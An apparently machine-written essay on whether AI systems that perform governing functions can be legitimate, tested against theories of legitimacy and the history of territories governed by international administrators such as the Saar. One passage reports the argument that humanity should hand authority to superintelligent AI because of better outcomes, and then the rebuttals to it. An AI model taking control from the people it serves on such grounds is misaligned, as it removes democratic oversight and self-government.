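# Where legitimacy comes from for AI systems that exercise governing functions

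## Legitimacy and government by outside administrators

Political legitimacy is a ruler's right to rule or, in another use of the word, the belief among the ruled that the ruler has that right. Competent government often fails to bring legitimacy. An authority can keep order and balance its budget, and the inhabitants may still want it gone. In June 1923 the leaders of the political parties in the Saar Basin, a German coal district then governed by a League of Nations commission, wrote a note of protest, which Stahn quotes in *Accountability And Legitimacy In Practice*. They complained of being ignored and wrote very little about whether the commission's decrees were good. The commission had published decrees without hearing the elected Advisory Council, they wrote, and when it did hear the council it followed the advice only on minor matters. Every decree opened with a phrase about consulting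 the people's elected representatives, and the people had come to read that phrase as an insult.

The same question now applies to AI. Governments let software decide, or help decide, who gets a benefit, a school grade or a public contract, and some people argue that AI should take over more of government because it would do the work better. Even if they are right, it remains an open question whether the machine, or whoever runs it, would have a right to rule. Outcome-based theories of legitimacy hold that an authority can be justified by serving people well. Input-based theories hold that its legitimacy comes from those people's choice or participation. AI systems have no record of ruling anybody outright that could settle the matter yet, but appointed outsiders have a record that goes back a century.

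### What the words mean

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, start by distinguishing two senses of legitimacy. An institution has normative legitimacy when it has the right to rule, whatever anyone believes about it. Ruling here means issuing rules and trying to secure compliance by attaching disadvantages to breaking them or benefits to following them. A football referee whom the league has properly appointed has the right to award a penalty even if the whole stadium believes otherwise. An authority has descriptive legitimacy, which they call sociological legitimacy, when the people it governs believe it has this right. A passer-by in a yellow vest who directs cars around an accident has descriptive legitimacy as long as the drivers believe he is a police officer, even though he has no right to direct them.

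The right to rule and public acceptance can easily exist without each other, and arguments about legitimacy tend to shift from one to the other. Buchanan and Keohane point out that people who disagree about whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate are usually disagreeing about whether it has the right to rule, not about what an opinion poll would show. A survey showing that most people accept an authority therefore doesn't settle whether it has that right, although some theories count acceptance as part of the answer.

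Belief also matters for practical reasons. The sociologist Max Weber, whose account opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), thought that an order people believe in is more stable than one they follow out of habit or self-interest. He traced this belief to three sources: long tradition, faith in a particular leader, and trust in the legality of the rules. The political theorist David Beetham objected that this account leaves out people's own standards. For him, power is legitimate when it can be justified by what the governed believe, which is a more demanding test than whether they approve of it. On his view, people brought up to expect elections will judge an appointed governor by that expectation, even if the governor provides good roads.

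Both senses of legitimacy differ from justice. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution can deserve support without being fully just, partly because people disagree about what justice requires and partly because progress towards it needs working institutions. They also hold that accepting an authority means having a reason to follow its rules that doesn't depend on liking each rule. A club member who agreed to the club's rules has such a reason to follow even the silly ones. Someone who complies only when a decision looks sensible treats the authority as an adviser.

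Public consent, the third term, means here only the continuing acceptance of an authority by those it governs, as shown by votes, surveys, compliance or protest. Philosophers often mean something stronger by "consent". In John Locke's theory, a person's consent, given openly or tacitly, is what binds that person to obey. Tenants give public consent when they keep paying the service charge that a managing agent sets, and they begin to withdraw it when half the building withholds payment. Some signs of consent reveal more than others. Tenants may pay because they think the agent is entitled to the money, because the lifts work, or because they fear eviction, and an observer cannot tell which from the payments alone. The observer would learn much more from a secret ballot on keeping the agent.

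Someone has technocratic authority when they hold the power to make decisions because of their expertise rather than an election. A food inspector who can close a restaurant is an example. The philosopher Richard Friedman distinguished being *in* authority, which is a matter of position, from being *an* authority, which is a matter of knowledge. The inspector is an authority on hygiene because of what she knows. She is in authority over the restaurant because a law gave her that position, and in a democracy, elected representatives passed that law. Her expertise makes her a sensible choice for the job, but a microbiologist who knew more than she does could not close the restaurant without the same legal power.

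A governing function is the use of public power to make rules, apply them to people, allocate public money or settle disputes. A council office performs one when it decides whether a family qualifies for help with its rent. Much of government consists of small decisions like this, and automation has mostly begun with them.

### Government by appointed outsiders

A territorial administration is the government of a territory, in whole or in large part, by an international body or its appointee. Lawyers disagree about how broadly to define the term. Sicilianos, in *L'administration territoriale par les Nations Unies*, a preliminary report for the Institute of International Law, describes a narrow reading that covers only cases where an international organisation replaces the state and governs directly, as the UN did in Kosovo and East Timor. He prefers a broader reading that also covers supervision,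 in which local authorities keep their usual powers but an international official oversees them, like the High Representative whom the 1995 Dayton peace agreement installed in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Direct rule may leave the inhabitants without an elected government for a time, whereas under supervision they elect politicians whom an outsider can overrule.

The inhabitants do not choose the administrator. The League's Council appointed the commission that ran the Saar, and the UN Secretary-General appoints the Special Representative who heads a UN mission. In most cases, Sicilianos writes, the interested parties first agree to hand over governmental tasks, and a UN body, usually the Security Council, gives effect to the agreement. In others, the Council imposes the administration under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it take binding measures for the sake of international peace.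 Even when there is an agreement, the parties to it are governments and armed movements, which may not represent the people living there. East Timor is a partial exception. Its people had voted for independence in an internationally supervised referendum before the UN took over, as Southey notes in *The Security Council as Architect?* (2025), but that vote did not choose the UN officials who would govern them.

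Outside administrators have held far wider powers than any earlier peacekeeping operation had. The introduction to a set of journal articles, *Authority Building in International Administered Territories*, reproduces a list of these powers by the political scientist Richard Caplan. Administrators could make and enforce local laws and control a territory's entire public finances. They could hire and dismiss officials, set up a central bank, run customs and schools, regulate the media and local business, rule on rival claims to property, and rebuild and operate the public utilities. Stahn records that the UN mission's first regulation in Kosovo gave all legislative and executive authority to one person, the Special Representative. Such regulations took effect directly, with no local parliament to pass them.

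Checks on these powers were weak. According to Sicilianos, no local or international court has jurisdiction to decide whether the UN has kept to its mandate or respected fundamental rights where it governs directly. He doesn't think the territory's own courts should decide this, since the administration set up the legal order in which they sit, but he is troubled that the UN never created an alternative. Stahn sees a double standard in missions acting as a substitute for the state while claiming the privileges and immunities of an international organisation. This matters to the dispute between the theories because people who resent such a government may object to its lack of accountability as much as to its origin, and a record of protest alone won't always show which.

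Some accounts trace government by outside administrators to the free city of Kraków, which the Congress of Vienna created in 1815. The League of Nations gave the practice its modern form. Under the Treaty of Versailles, the League governed the Saar from 1920 to 1935 and took on certain responsibilities for the Free City of Danzig, now Gdańsk. In 1933–34 it also ran Leticia, a Colombian district that Peruvian forces had occupied, while the two states negotiated. After the Second World War, diplomats drew up permanent international regimes for Trieste and Jerusalem, but neither came into being. The UN administered West New Guinea for a few months in the early 1960s, between Dutch and Indonesian rule. It also claimed responsibility for Namibia, though South Africa, which held the territory, objected.

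International missions multiplied quickly after the Cold War. The UN took charge of large parts of Cambodia's administration in 1992–93 and governed Eastern Slavonia, a Serb-held region of Croatia, from 1996 to 1998. The European Union administered the divided Bosnian city of Mostar from 1994 to 1996. Missions in Kosovo and East Timor followed in 1999. The League had mostly been keeping territories out of dispute between states, while the administrators of the 1990s were supposed to build a state, with courts, banks and elections, and then leave. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman asked whether a period of "benevolent foreign autocracy" could produce legitimate national government. *Authority Building* says that the administrators' right to rule was justified by the claim that a stable democratic state is necessary for lasting peace, not by the consent of the governed. The justification therefore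 depended on results that had not yet been achieved.

### What such administrations can test

Territories run by international administrators come unusually close to a test of whether good results can legitimate a ruler. In an ordinary democracy, the effect of good results is very hard to separate from the effect of elections, because a popular government has usually both won an election and done something useful in office. The inhabitants of these territories had not elected the international administrators. The administrators justified their position by competence and impartiality, held enough power to be answerable for much of what happened, and left a record of what they achieved and how the inhabitants responded. The Security Council set up the missions in Kosovo and East Timor within months of each other, on almost identical resolutions, so differences in how people received them must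 come largely from something other than the mandate.

Several factors confound the test. The administrators were foreigners, and hostility to foreign rule can look just like hostility to unelected rule. Most of the territories had just come through a war, often with two communities that wanted opposite things, so any policy would have offended somebody. Some of the diplomats and politicians who got the jobs were hardly experts. And because each administration was meant to be temporary, people may have tolerated it because they expected it to end. The cases are still useful, but a single one proves little, and most of the evidence comes from comparing them.

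Outside administration is in use again, at least on paper. In November 2025 the UN Security Council, in *Resolution 2803 (2025)*, welcomed a Board of Peace, chaired by US President Donald Trump, as a "transitional administration" for Gaza and authorised it until the end of 2027. Under the Board, a "technocratic, apolitical" committee of Palestinians is to run day-to-day administration until the Palestinian Authority has completed a reform programme and can take control. Southey observes that the Board, unlike the missions in Kosovo and East Timor, is not a UN organ, and that the arrangement lacks Palestinian consent. Global Observatory's *From Ambiguous Governance to Stabilization Failure in Gaza* (2026) adds that the Council never defined how Palestinians would express such consent. The committee was formed in January 2026, with 15 members led by the engineer Ali Shaath. In July Hamas dissolved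 its own administrative body in Gaza and announced that it was transferring power to the committee, according to Xinhua's *Palestinian technocratic committee says ready to govern Gaza* (2026). But in late November the committee was still working from outside the territory, according to Xinhua's *Hamas accuses "Board of Peace" of failing to bring technocratic committee* (2026). Israel had not let the committee in, and Lee and Magdy (2026), in *Board of Peace officials are briefing Trump and UN on Gaza developments*, describe the American ambassador to the UN urging Israel to admit it.

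Gaza therefore cannot yet support either theory. The committee has had no chance to produce results, so there is no way to test whether good results earn acceptance. Nor is there a way to test whether people reject rulers they did not choose, because residents have not yet lived under the committee. Hamas's offer to hand over power is a statement by an armed organisation and reveals little about what other inhabitants think. The stalemate also has causes outside both theories, chiefly Israel's refusal to let the committee in and the unresolved disarmament of Hamas. If the committee gets in, the evidence will still need careful interpretation, because residents may blame it for shortages it has no power to fix.

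### Three degrees of AI involvement

AI can take part in government to very different degrees, and the question of legitimacy changes with the degree. In the mildest case, it advises an official. In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a computed risk score and then rules as he or she thinks right. The judge keeps the authority, at least formally, but how much he or she keeps in practice depends on how often the ruling departs from the score. If busy officials nearly always follow a system's advice, the system is making most of the decisions, even if its legal role is only advisory.

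Software can also decide under an official's name. Australian social security law allows the head of the responsible department to use computer programs to make decisions, and treats each decision as the department head's own, even if nobody looked at the individual case. Such software is called an automated decision system, a term that covers anything from a fixed formula to a language model, provided it makes or largely determines an official decision. Many of these systems involve no AI in the current sense. England's 2020 exam grades and Australia's notorious welfare debts came from fairly simple calculations. The system's right to decide comes from the official, who has it from a statute and ultimately from voters. People can dispute whether a power that parliament gave to an accountable person still carries its authority when a program exercises it thousands of times a day.

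If an AI system held authority itself, the law would recognise its decisions as binding in their own right, and they would not legally belong to any minister or civil servant. The system could not rely on an official's authority, so it would need its own claim to legitimacy, based on its results, some act of public choice, or both. This position most resembles that of the international administrators, who issued laws in their own name.

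AI systems now routinely advise officials, and for years they have made decisions under an official's name in areas such as tax and welfare. No state appears to have given an AI system legal authority of its own. Albania came closest in title when it named an AI "minister" in 2025, but the decree made the prime minister responsible for the system.

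## Outcome-based and input-based theories and what each predicts

The usual terms for the dispute about results come from Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist who studied the European Union. He treated Abraham Lincoln's "by the people" and "for the people" as separate grounds for accepting a decision. A decision has input legitimacy when it reflects what the people want, as expressed in elections and other kinds of participation. It has output legitimacy when it promotes their common welfare, usually by solving a problem that none of them could solve alone.

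Scharpf thought that output legitimacy could exist where input legitimacy could not. A minority will accept losing a vote only if it trusts the majority to look after its interests too, and that trust usually depends on a sense of being one people. Citizens without that sense can still share an interest in clean water or a stable currency, so output legitimacy may seem well suited to a territory divided by war. But Scharpf's argument does not justify autocracy, because he counted elections among the things that make governments produce good results. Politicians who expect to face the voters have a reason to serve them. An administrator appointed by outsiders may have the expertise but lacks this electoral incentive.

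### The case for judging rulers by results

Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, calls the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory the most prominent and influential account of legitimate authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He answered that authority is a service that helps people do what they already have reason to do.

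The core of the theory is the normal justification thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) quotes in full. The normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the other "is likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" if he treats the first person's directives as binding and tries to follow them than if he tries to act on those reasons directly. Suppose a war has contaminated some of a town's wells. The residents have reason not to drink from those wells whether or not anyone orders them to stop. If a health officer can test the water and they cannot, they will do better by following her list of closed wells than by tasting the water. On Raz's account, this gives her authority over which wells they use. Her order then replaces the residents' own weighing of the reasons, rather than adding one more reason to it. She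 must base the order on reasons that apply to the residents, such as their health.

Raz required more than better decisions. He added an independence condition, under which the matter must be one on which it is better to act correctly than to decide for oneself. In the encyclopedia's example, government psychologists could pick better friends for a man called Alf than he would, but Alf should still choose his own. Kirby traces the condition to Raz's view that people partly make their own lives valuable by choosing projects and relationships. Raz had individuals in mind, and he left room for a dispute about whole populations. The people of an administered territory may think that running their own schools matters more than having the best-run schools, and the normal justification thesis does not show that they are mistaken.

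Authority of this kind varies by person and by subject. A resident with her own laboratory may not need the health officer's list, and nobody has to follow the officer's views on religion. Raz therefore doubted that states have anything like the general authority they claim. He gave consent only a small role. According to Kirby, consent can give authority to a regime that would otherwise fall just short of it, but not to one that serves people badly.

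In his 2006 article Raz wrote that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects". People who can't tell whether a ruler meets the conditions can follow the right ruler only by luck. Kirby argues that this fits badly with Raz's view that a government may act on true beliefs about the good when its citizens hold false ones. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, doubts that ordinary people can often know whether an authority meets the conditions. They may have no way to weigh better decisions against the value of deciding for themselves, and in many matters it is vague which decision would be better. This worry is much less pressing for decisions about wells than for decisions about constitutions.

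Allen Buchanan reached an outcome-based position through human rights. He held that a government is morally justified in wielding power if it does a credible job of protecting the most basic rights of everyone under it, respects those rights in doing so, and did not seize power from a legitimate government. He added two qualifications that matter for outside administrators. First, a government needs democratic authorisation where that is possible, so an administration might be legitimate in the months after a war but lose legitimacy once it could hold fair elections and did not. Second, a legitimate government is not automatically entitled to obedience. Brinkmann (2024) goes further in *An instrumentalist theory of political legitimacy*, arguing that political power is justified primarily by its outcomes. Oberdiek's (2025) *Review Of "An Instrumentalist Theory Of Political Legitimacy" By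 M. Brinkmann* describes the theory as valuing consent and democracy only so far as they promote justice.

The best argument for outcome-based theories is that people can refuse consent for bad reasons. If authority needed everyone's consent, a landowner could exempt himself from a perfectly just state because he disliked paying for other people's children. Protecting people from violence seems too urgent to wait for his agreement. Voting raises a similar difficulty, since a fair vote can give a majority the power to drive out its neighbours.

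### Why good results may not be enough

A. John Simmons defends the strictest input-based view. He argues that every person has a right not to have duties imposed by others, and that only that person's own consent can waive it. Silence can count as consent, but only if everybody understands that it does, objecting is easy, and the objector would not suffer too much for it. Staying in the country where one was born fails this test for most people. David Hume had already compared someone who stays to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who "consents" to the captain's command only because he would drown if he left.

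Simmons tests outcome-based theories by imagining that one state annexes part of another against the will of the people there, then governs them justly. Most readers think the annexing state still has no right to rule them, but it would have that right if justice and good order were sufficient for legitimacy. Defenders of outcome-based theories reply that real annexing states nearly always mistreat the people they annex, and that readers' intuition draws on that history. International administrations weaken this reply because, at their best, they came close to governing benevolently without seeking territory.

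He also objects that a ruler's competence doesn't explain why people should obey that ruler in particular. Amnesty International does valuable work, but it can't bill people who never joined. Likewise, a territory's urgent need for competent government doesn't show that any particular commission or mission is entitled to govern it. The usual answer is that a territory can have only one land registry and one criminal code, so people who want to treat their neighbours justly must follow whichever set of rules is in force. That answer best supports whoever is already in charge, which is a weakness if the question is who should have been put in charge.

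On Simmons's view, hardly any state is legitimate, because hardly anyone has consented to one. Simmons accepts this but softens it by distinguishing legitimacy from justification. A state can be morally justified without being legitimate, and only legitimacy creates a duty to obey (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Political Legitimacy"). But because the theory counts elected governments as illegitimate along with appointed ones, it can't explain what was specially wrong with the appointed ones.

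Anna Stilz tries to preserve the objection to annexation without requiring each person's consent. She argues that people have an interest in living under institutions that in some way reflect their own judgments and priorities. Without that, large parts of life can come to seem hostile and beyond their grasp. She requires the population to broadly affirm its political community and its basic procedures, but sets aside the objections of those who reject basic justice. The encyclopedia's entry on authority questions whether her theory differs in practice from an outcome-based one. The two give the same answers unless people may reasonably reject a just government because it is not theirs.

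Thomas Christiano bases the case for democracy on equality. People disagree about how to arrange their common life, and everyone's judgment is fallible and biased towards their own interests. An equal vote treats them as equals in a way they can all see. Someone who overrides the result, even for good reasons, ranks his own judgment above everyone else's. Christiano limits majority power, because a majority that strips some citizens of basic rights has abandoned the equality that gave its decisions authority. On this theory, an elected council has a claim to authority that an appointed commission lacks, even when the commission makes better decisions.

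Several philosophers, including Stephen Darwall, have attacked Raz's test directly. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) imagines a financial adviser whose instructions would make her client richer than his own judgment would. The client would be foolish to ignore her, but she can't demand that he obey or hold him to account if he doesn't. Darwall concludes that Raz offers the wrong kind of reasons for authority. Raz could reply that nobody has to pursue wealth, so the adviser is only making conditional recommendations, and that the independence condition may leave people to manage their own money as they choose. He also separated the power to impose a duty from the right to demand that people carry it out. This distinction defends the thesis but narrows it considerably, because rulers usually want both.

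In Christiano's harsher counterexample, George, an opponent of the Nazis, agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he knows he will be worse at it than anyone else they could hire. By following their orders, he keeps the job and slows production, which is what he has most reason to do. The normal justification thesis then appears to imply that the Nazis have authority over him. Nathan Adams would repair the theory by requiring that an authority be trustworthy and accept responsibility for its power over others, but legitimacy would then no longer depend on results alone.

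David Estlund's objection is the most relevant to rule by experts and machines. He breaks the case for expert rule into three claims: that some political decisions are better than others, that some people know better than the rest which these are, and that their knowledge entitles them to rule. He accepts the first two but denies the third, because political power needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and they can reasonably reject any list of who the experts are. Giving graduates extra votes, for instance, might raise the average level of knowledge but also give more weight to prejudices that graduates share and nobody has yet noticed. Himma makes a similar complaint against Raz in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*.

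Estlund thinks democratic decisions have authority partly because democracy tends to do better than chance. If fairness were all that mattered, a coin toss would do as well as an election, since it also gives everyone an equal chance. Scott Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority*, argues that Raz's normal justification thesis misses what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the thesis can't explain why democratic decisions should be sounder than others. Most people in this debate think both the source of power and its effects matter, but they disagree about whether enough of one can make up for a lack of the other.

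### The process in between

Vivien Schmidt, another scholar of the European Union, argued that Scharpf's pair leaves out what happens between the vote and the result. She called the missing part throughput legitimacy. It covers how competently officials work, whether they explain themselves, whether outsiders can see what they are doing, and whether affected groups get a hearing. She thought that more openness could not make up for a bad policy or a missing election, but that a corrupt or secretive process could discredit even good policies and elected governments.

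The psychologist Tom Tyler found evidence that people who think a procedure is fair can accept an authority even when it decides against them. He and his colleagues interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. Among those who had dealt with the police or the courts, how the experience changed their view of the authorities depended mainly on whether they thought the procedure was fair, and much less on whether they had won. People who thought the authorities were legitimate were also more likely to say that they obeyed the law.

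His evidence has limits when the ruler's own appointment is in dispute. The Chicagoans were judging officials of an established, elected government, and probably few of them doubted that Chicago should have courts. A courteous hearing may do less to legitimize a governor who people don't think should hold office. People can also feel fairly treated when the procedure was unfair, since an official can listen politely to an objection after making up his mind.

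### The same argument about AI

The results-based case for algorithmic government starts from the failings of elections. Voters can be badly informed or hostile to minorities, and populist governments have often weakened the courts and rights that protect people from a majority. Software might focus debate on what a policy would do. For example, it could estimate how many refugees a proposed expulsion rule would send back to torture, so that citizens would debate that estimate instead of a slogan. In cautious versions, parliament decides which questions go to the software, and citizens can challenge the answers. Because such a system informs a democracy or carries out its orders, it needs no right to rule of its own, and most of Estlund's objection does not apply to it.

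Even modest automation changes what officials do. Georg Wenzelburger and Pascal König identify a "legitimacy gap" in *The legitimacy gap of algorithmic decision-making in the public sector* (2021). According to Prien's summary in *New article on the legitimacy gap of algorithmic decision-making*, an agency that automates can obtain particular outcomes by adjusting the system's parameters in advance, so the traditional basis of administrative legitimacy no longer suffices. An imaginary office might screen 10,000 benefit claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. At one setting, its software catches 180 frauds and wrongly stops 900 honest claimants. At another, it catches 120 and wrongly stops 100. Somebody has to decide whether catching 60 more frauds justifies leaving 800 more honest claimants without money. A clerk applying a statute never faced that choice in this form, and parliament probably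 never made it. Good performance can't show which setting is right, because the setting determines what the office will count as good performance.

In a 2016 article on the "threat of algocracy", the philosopher John Danaher applied Estlund's argument to government organised around algorithms. He argued that public decisions are legitimate only if the people affected can take part in them and understand them. Relying on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding, and the temptation to rely on them grows as they improve. Danaher considered resisting such systems and adapting people and institutions to them, but was not confident that either would work. Someone who judges legitimacy by results can reject his premise, since patients rightly rely on trials and death rates when they take medicines whose chemistry they do not understand.

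That reply meets Raz's condition that people be able to know that an authority serves them, at least where outcomes can be counted. It works poorly for deciding how much disability a person must have before the public pays for her care. No later event shows which answer was correct, so a machine can't build a record of getting it right.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that "performance doesn't guarantee recognition" and that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown crisis of legitimacy. Its main example is social media, which gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public still asked why a handful of companies should set the rules. The example is suggestive, but many of those critics also thought the platforms were doing harm, so it is hard to tell resentment of the companies' power from dissatisfaction with what they did.

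In November 2026 the disagreement became public among the heads of the AI companies. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on a view she described as common inside Anthropic. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Their reported reasoning was based on outcomes. Once AI could demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control would be irrational or even unethical. Supporters compared this to self-driving cars, arguing that if statistics show the cars are safer, people should drive much less.

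Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026 he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would "really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he suggested a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps on the basis of human values. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if humans made worse decisions. That remark is close to Raz's independence condition, but it doesn't specify which cases.

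Rival executives responded by stressing human control. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Dean Ball, whose team at OpenAI studies how free societies should adapt to AI, called the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus" and "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though he added that not everyone who expects a handover thinks it would be good. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, said that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents", a religious objection that does not depend on how safe AI proves to be.

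Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that people should not trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that faster decisions would not justify giving up self-government. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the same phrase Altman had used about a gradual handover earlier that month. Axios stood by its report.

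Amodei distinguished governing from completing tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he said that giving AI more freedom in such tasks was often desirable and "will save a lot of lives", though he had mixed views and thought some uses might need to slow down or stop. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans.

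None of the executives in this exchange defended government by AI under his own name. The case for it came from unnamed employees and from older remarks about particular fields. The executives also had commercial reasons to sound reassuring, because Anthropic had sold shares to the public the week before and some AI leaders privately feared a political backlash. Their statements are therefore poor evidence of what the industry believes. The line Amodei drew is also hard to apply to public administration. Deciding whether a family qualifies for rent assistance is a governing function, but software could complete the whole task.

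### What should happen to public consent

Raz and Simmons both wrote about normative legitimacy rather than predicting unrest, so a loss of public support can't by itself refute either theory. If the inhabitants of a well-run territory turn against its administrators, Raz can say that they have misjudged their own interests. Simmons can likewise say that crowds who cheer a dictator haven't thereby consented to his rule.

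What the governed believe can still affect whether rule is legitimate. On Stilz's view, their attitudes are part of what makes rule legitimate, so a lasting and reasonable rejection counts directly against a ruler. Even on Raz's view, an authority that people ignore can't coordinate them, so it stops delivering the results that justified it. People who argue for more government by AI also tend to assume that the public will come to accept whatever works, and the record of appointed administrators can test that prediction.

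If results drive consent, it should rise and fall with services and security, whoever is in charge. If the source and control of power drive it, consent should fall even if results stay the same, and recover when the inhabitants get a real share of power. The other explanations in the table could produce similar patterns, so we need evidence that distinguishes between them.

| Main influence on consent | Pattern to expect | Evidence against it |
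|---|---|---|
| Results | Consent follows services and security | Consent falls while both hold steady or improve |
| Source and control | Consent falls despite good results and recovers when power is shared | Better services alone restore it, or a real transfer of power does nothing |
| Fairness of process | Consent changes with hearings, reasons and review, under the same rulers | Abuses and reforms of procedure leave it unchanged |
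| Nationalism | People reject foreigners, or rulers they link with another community | They resent unelected compatriots just as much |
| Rising expectations | Consent falls after early success, as people come to want more | It is low from the start, or falls most where nothing had improved |
| Results that were never good | Consent is low because government was poor | Independent measures show that government was good |

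Nationalism is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from the input-based one. Comparing foreign governors with appointed officials from the territory itself would help. So would studying divided territories, where one community may welcome a foreign governor as protection against the other. If both communities live under the same unelected official and only one objects, the lack of an election can't be the whole explanation.

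Rising expectations complicate the results-based explanation but don't replace it. Alexis de Tocqueville observed that the French found the old monarchy hardest to bear when it had begun to improve. People emerging from a war may be grateful for quiet streets, but three years later they may judge the same administration by whether there are jobs. Consent would then fall even as every service improved, which looks like evidence for input-based theories. People's complaints can help separate the two explanations, because people usually say whether they want work or a vote.

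Consent might also depend on results until they are good enough, and then on who has control. People who fear for their lives may care little who appointed the police chief, but care a good deal once they are safe. If so, an administration's early popularity would be a poor guide to its popularity in its tenth year. A transfer of power can also change more than who governs. Foreign money may leave with the foreign officials, or a new local government may be popular only briefly. A recovery of consent is therefore stronger evidence that control matters if it lasts and services did not improve at the same time.

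### Measuring results apart from approval

All of these comparisons depend on measuring how well an administration governed separately from how popular it was. If popularity is the evidence of good results, an unpopular administration must have governed badly, and no case could disprove the results-based explanation. The opposite mistake is to treat every protest against a competent government as a demand for self-rule.

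Better measures of effectiveness include murder rates, hours of electricity, the time a court takes to decide a case, and the number of refugees able to return home. Votes, surveys, tax payment and protest provide evidence about consent, though each is ambiguous. Tax payment is especially so because it can be a sign that the administration collects revenue competently or that people accept it. People's views of the government can also affect how they rate public services in surveys. Someone who detests the government may rate its hospitals lower, and a supporter may overlook power cuts.

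The figures also need breaking down by group, because an administration can raise average income while one town loses its mine, or make one community safe by letting it drive out another. The choice of measures is partly political. Outside officials might judge themselves by how many refugees return and whether the budget balances, while the inhabitants care more about pensions or the language used in schools. An administration can then meet all its own targets and still fail by the standards of the people it governs. Its annual reports remain useful for dates and sums of money, but any claim in them that it governed well needs support from someone whose job did not depend on that judgment.

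## The Saar under the League of Nations, 1920–1935

In January 1935 the people of the Saar voted on whether to keep the international commission that had governed them for fifteen years. Hardly any other population governed by appointed outsiders has had that choice. About one voter in eleven wanted the commission to stay, although even its critics conceded that it had run the territory well. The result is hard to interpret, mainly because the voters were also choosing a country, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that competence doesn't earn consent.

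### A government answerable to Geneva

The commission was set up because of the Saar's coal. Germany had destroyed mines in northern France during the war, and the Treaty of Versailles gave France the Saar's mines as compensation, under the articles reproduced in the US State Department's *Section IV.—Saar Basin (Art. 45 to 50)*. France had wanted to annex the district, but nearly everyone there spoke German. The peacemakers settled on fifteen years of League government, followed by a vote.

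The US State Department's *Chapter II.—Government of the territory of the Saar Basin (16 to 33)* contains the rules for governing the Saar. The Governing Commission's five members were one French citizen, one native of the Saar, and three people from countries other than France and Germany. The League Council, a small body of member governments, appointed them for a year at a time and could remove them. The Commission decided by majority and held all the powers that the German Empire, Prussia and Bavaria had held there. It hired and dismissed officials, levied taxes, ran the railways and settled disputes over the meaning of the treaty's rules for the Saar. It did not control the mines, the largest industry, and the territory came under the French customs system.

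The inhabitants had a right to be consulted before the Commission changed a law or introduced a new tax, but they could vote only for local assemblies. In March 1922 the Commission added an Advisory Council of thirty members, elected by universal secret ballot. According to Vallely (1965), in *George Stephens and the Saar Basin Governing Commission*, the council could discuss only what the Commission put before it, under a chairman the Commission chose. Members received the budget but could not debate it. When they asked to put written questions to the Commission, the commissioners unanimously refused.

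The Commission defended itself by arguing that it could not answer both to the League and to a local parliament. R. D. Waugh, the Canadian commissioner in charge of finance, added that a council with a vote on the budget could veto anything the Commission did. He was right, but elected parliaments have that power, and the parties wanted it. *The Future Position of the Saar*, van der Goes van Naters's 1953 report for the Council of Europe, states that the Advisory Council rejected every decree it received and that the Commission ignored it. The parties had good reason to keep demanding more authority for the council, though they also used it as a platform for German propaganda.

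### Strikes, soldiers and the decrees of 1923

The first chairman, Victor Rault, was a French civil servant who spoke no German. He took charge of the interior, foreign affairs, commerce and labour. The Danish member had lived in Paris for years and the Belgian member sympathised with France, so Rault could nearly always count on a majority.

In August 1920 the territory's officials went on strike over their terms of employment. They also demanded some popular representation in government and an end to what was left of military rule. Rault declared martial law, a French general expelled about a hundred alleged pan-Germans, and the commissioner from the Saar resigned. Rault blamed Berlin, with some reason. The German interior ministry later assured the officials in a confidential circular that they remained German officials whatever oath they had sworn to the Commission.

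The miners struck on 5 February 1923 and stayed out for a hundred days. The official issue was wages, but historians generally see the strike as a protest against the French occupation of the Ruhr, another German coal district, which had begun a month earlier. On 7 March the Commission issued an emergency decree without consulting the Advisory Council. Anyone who spoke contemptuously of the Treaty of Versailles, or insulted the League or the Commission, could go to prison for up to five years. The Commission could also ban an offending daily newspaper for four weeks. Only Waugh voted against the decree, pointing out that earlier strikes had been orderly. In May a second decree banned picketing.

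The former British prime minister H. H. Asquith told the House of Commons that the March decree was the gravest blow yet to the League's moral authority. Britain pressed for an inquiry, and in July the League Council questioned all five commissioners in private. The strike had ended by then, and the Commission had withdrawn the decree and pardoned those convicted under it. In a mild resolution, the Council reminded the Commission to whom it was responsible. Van der Goes van Naters writes that tension eased immediately, because people now felt that the League could and would restrain the Commission.

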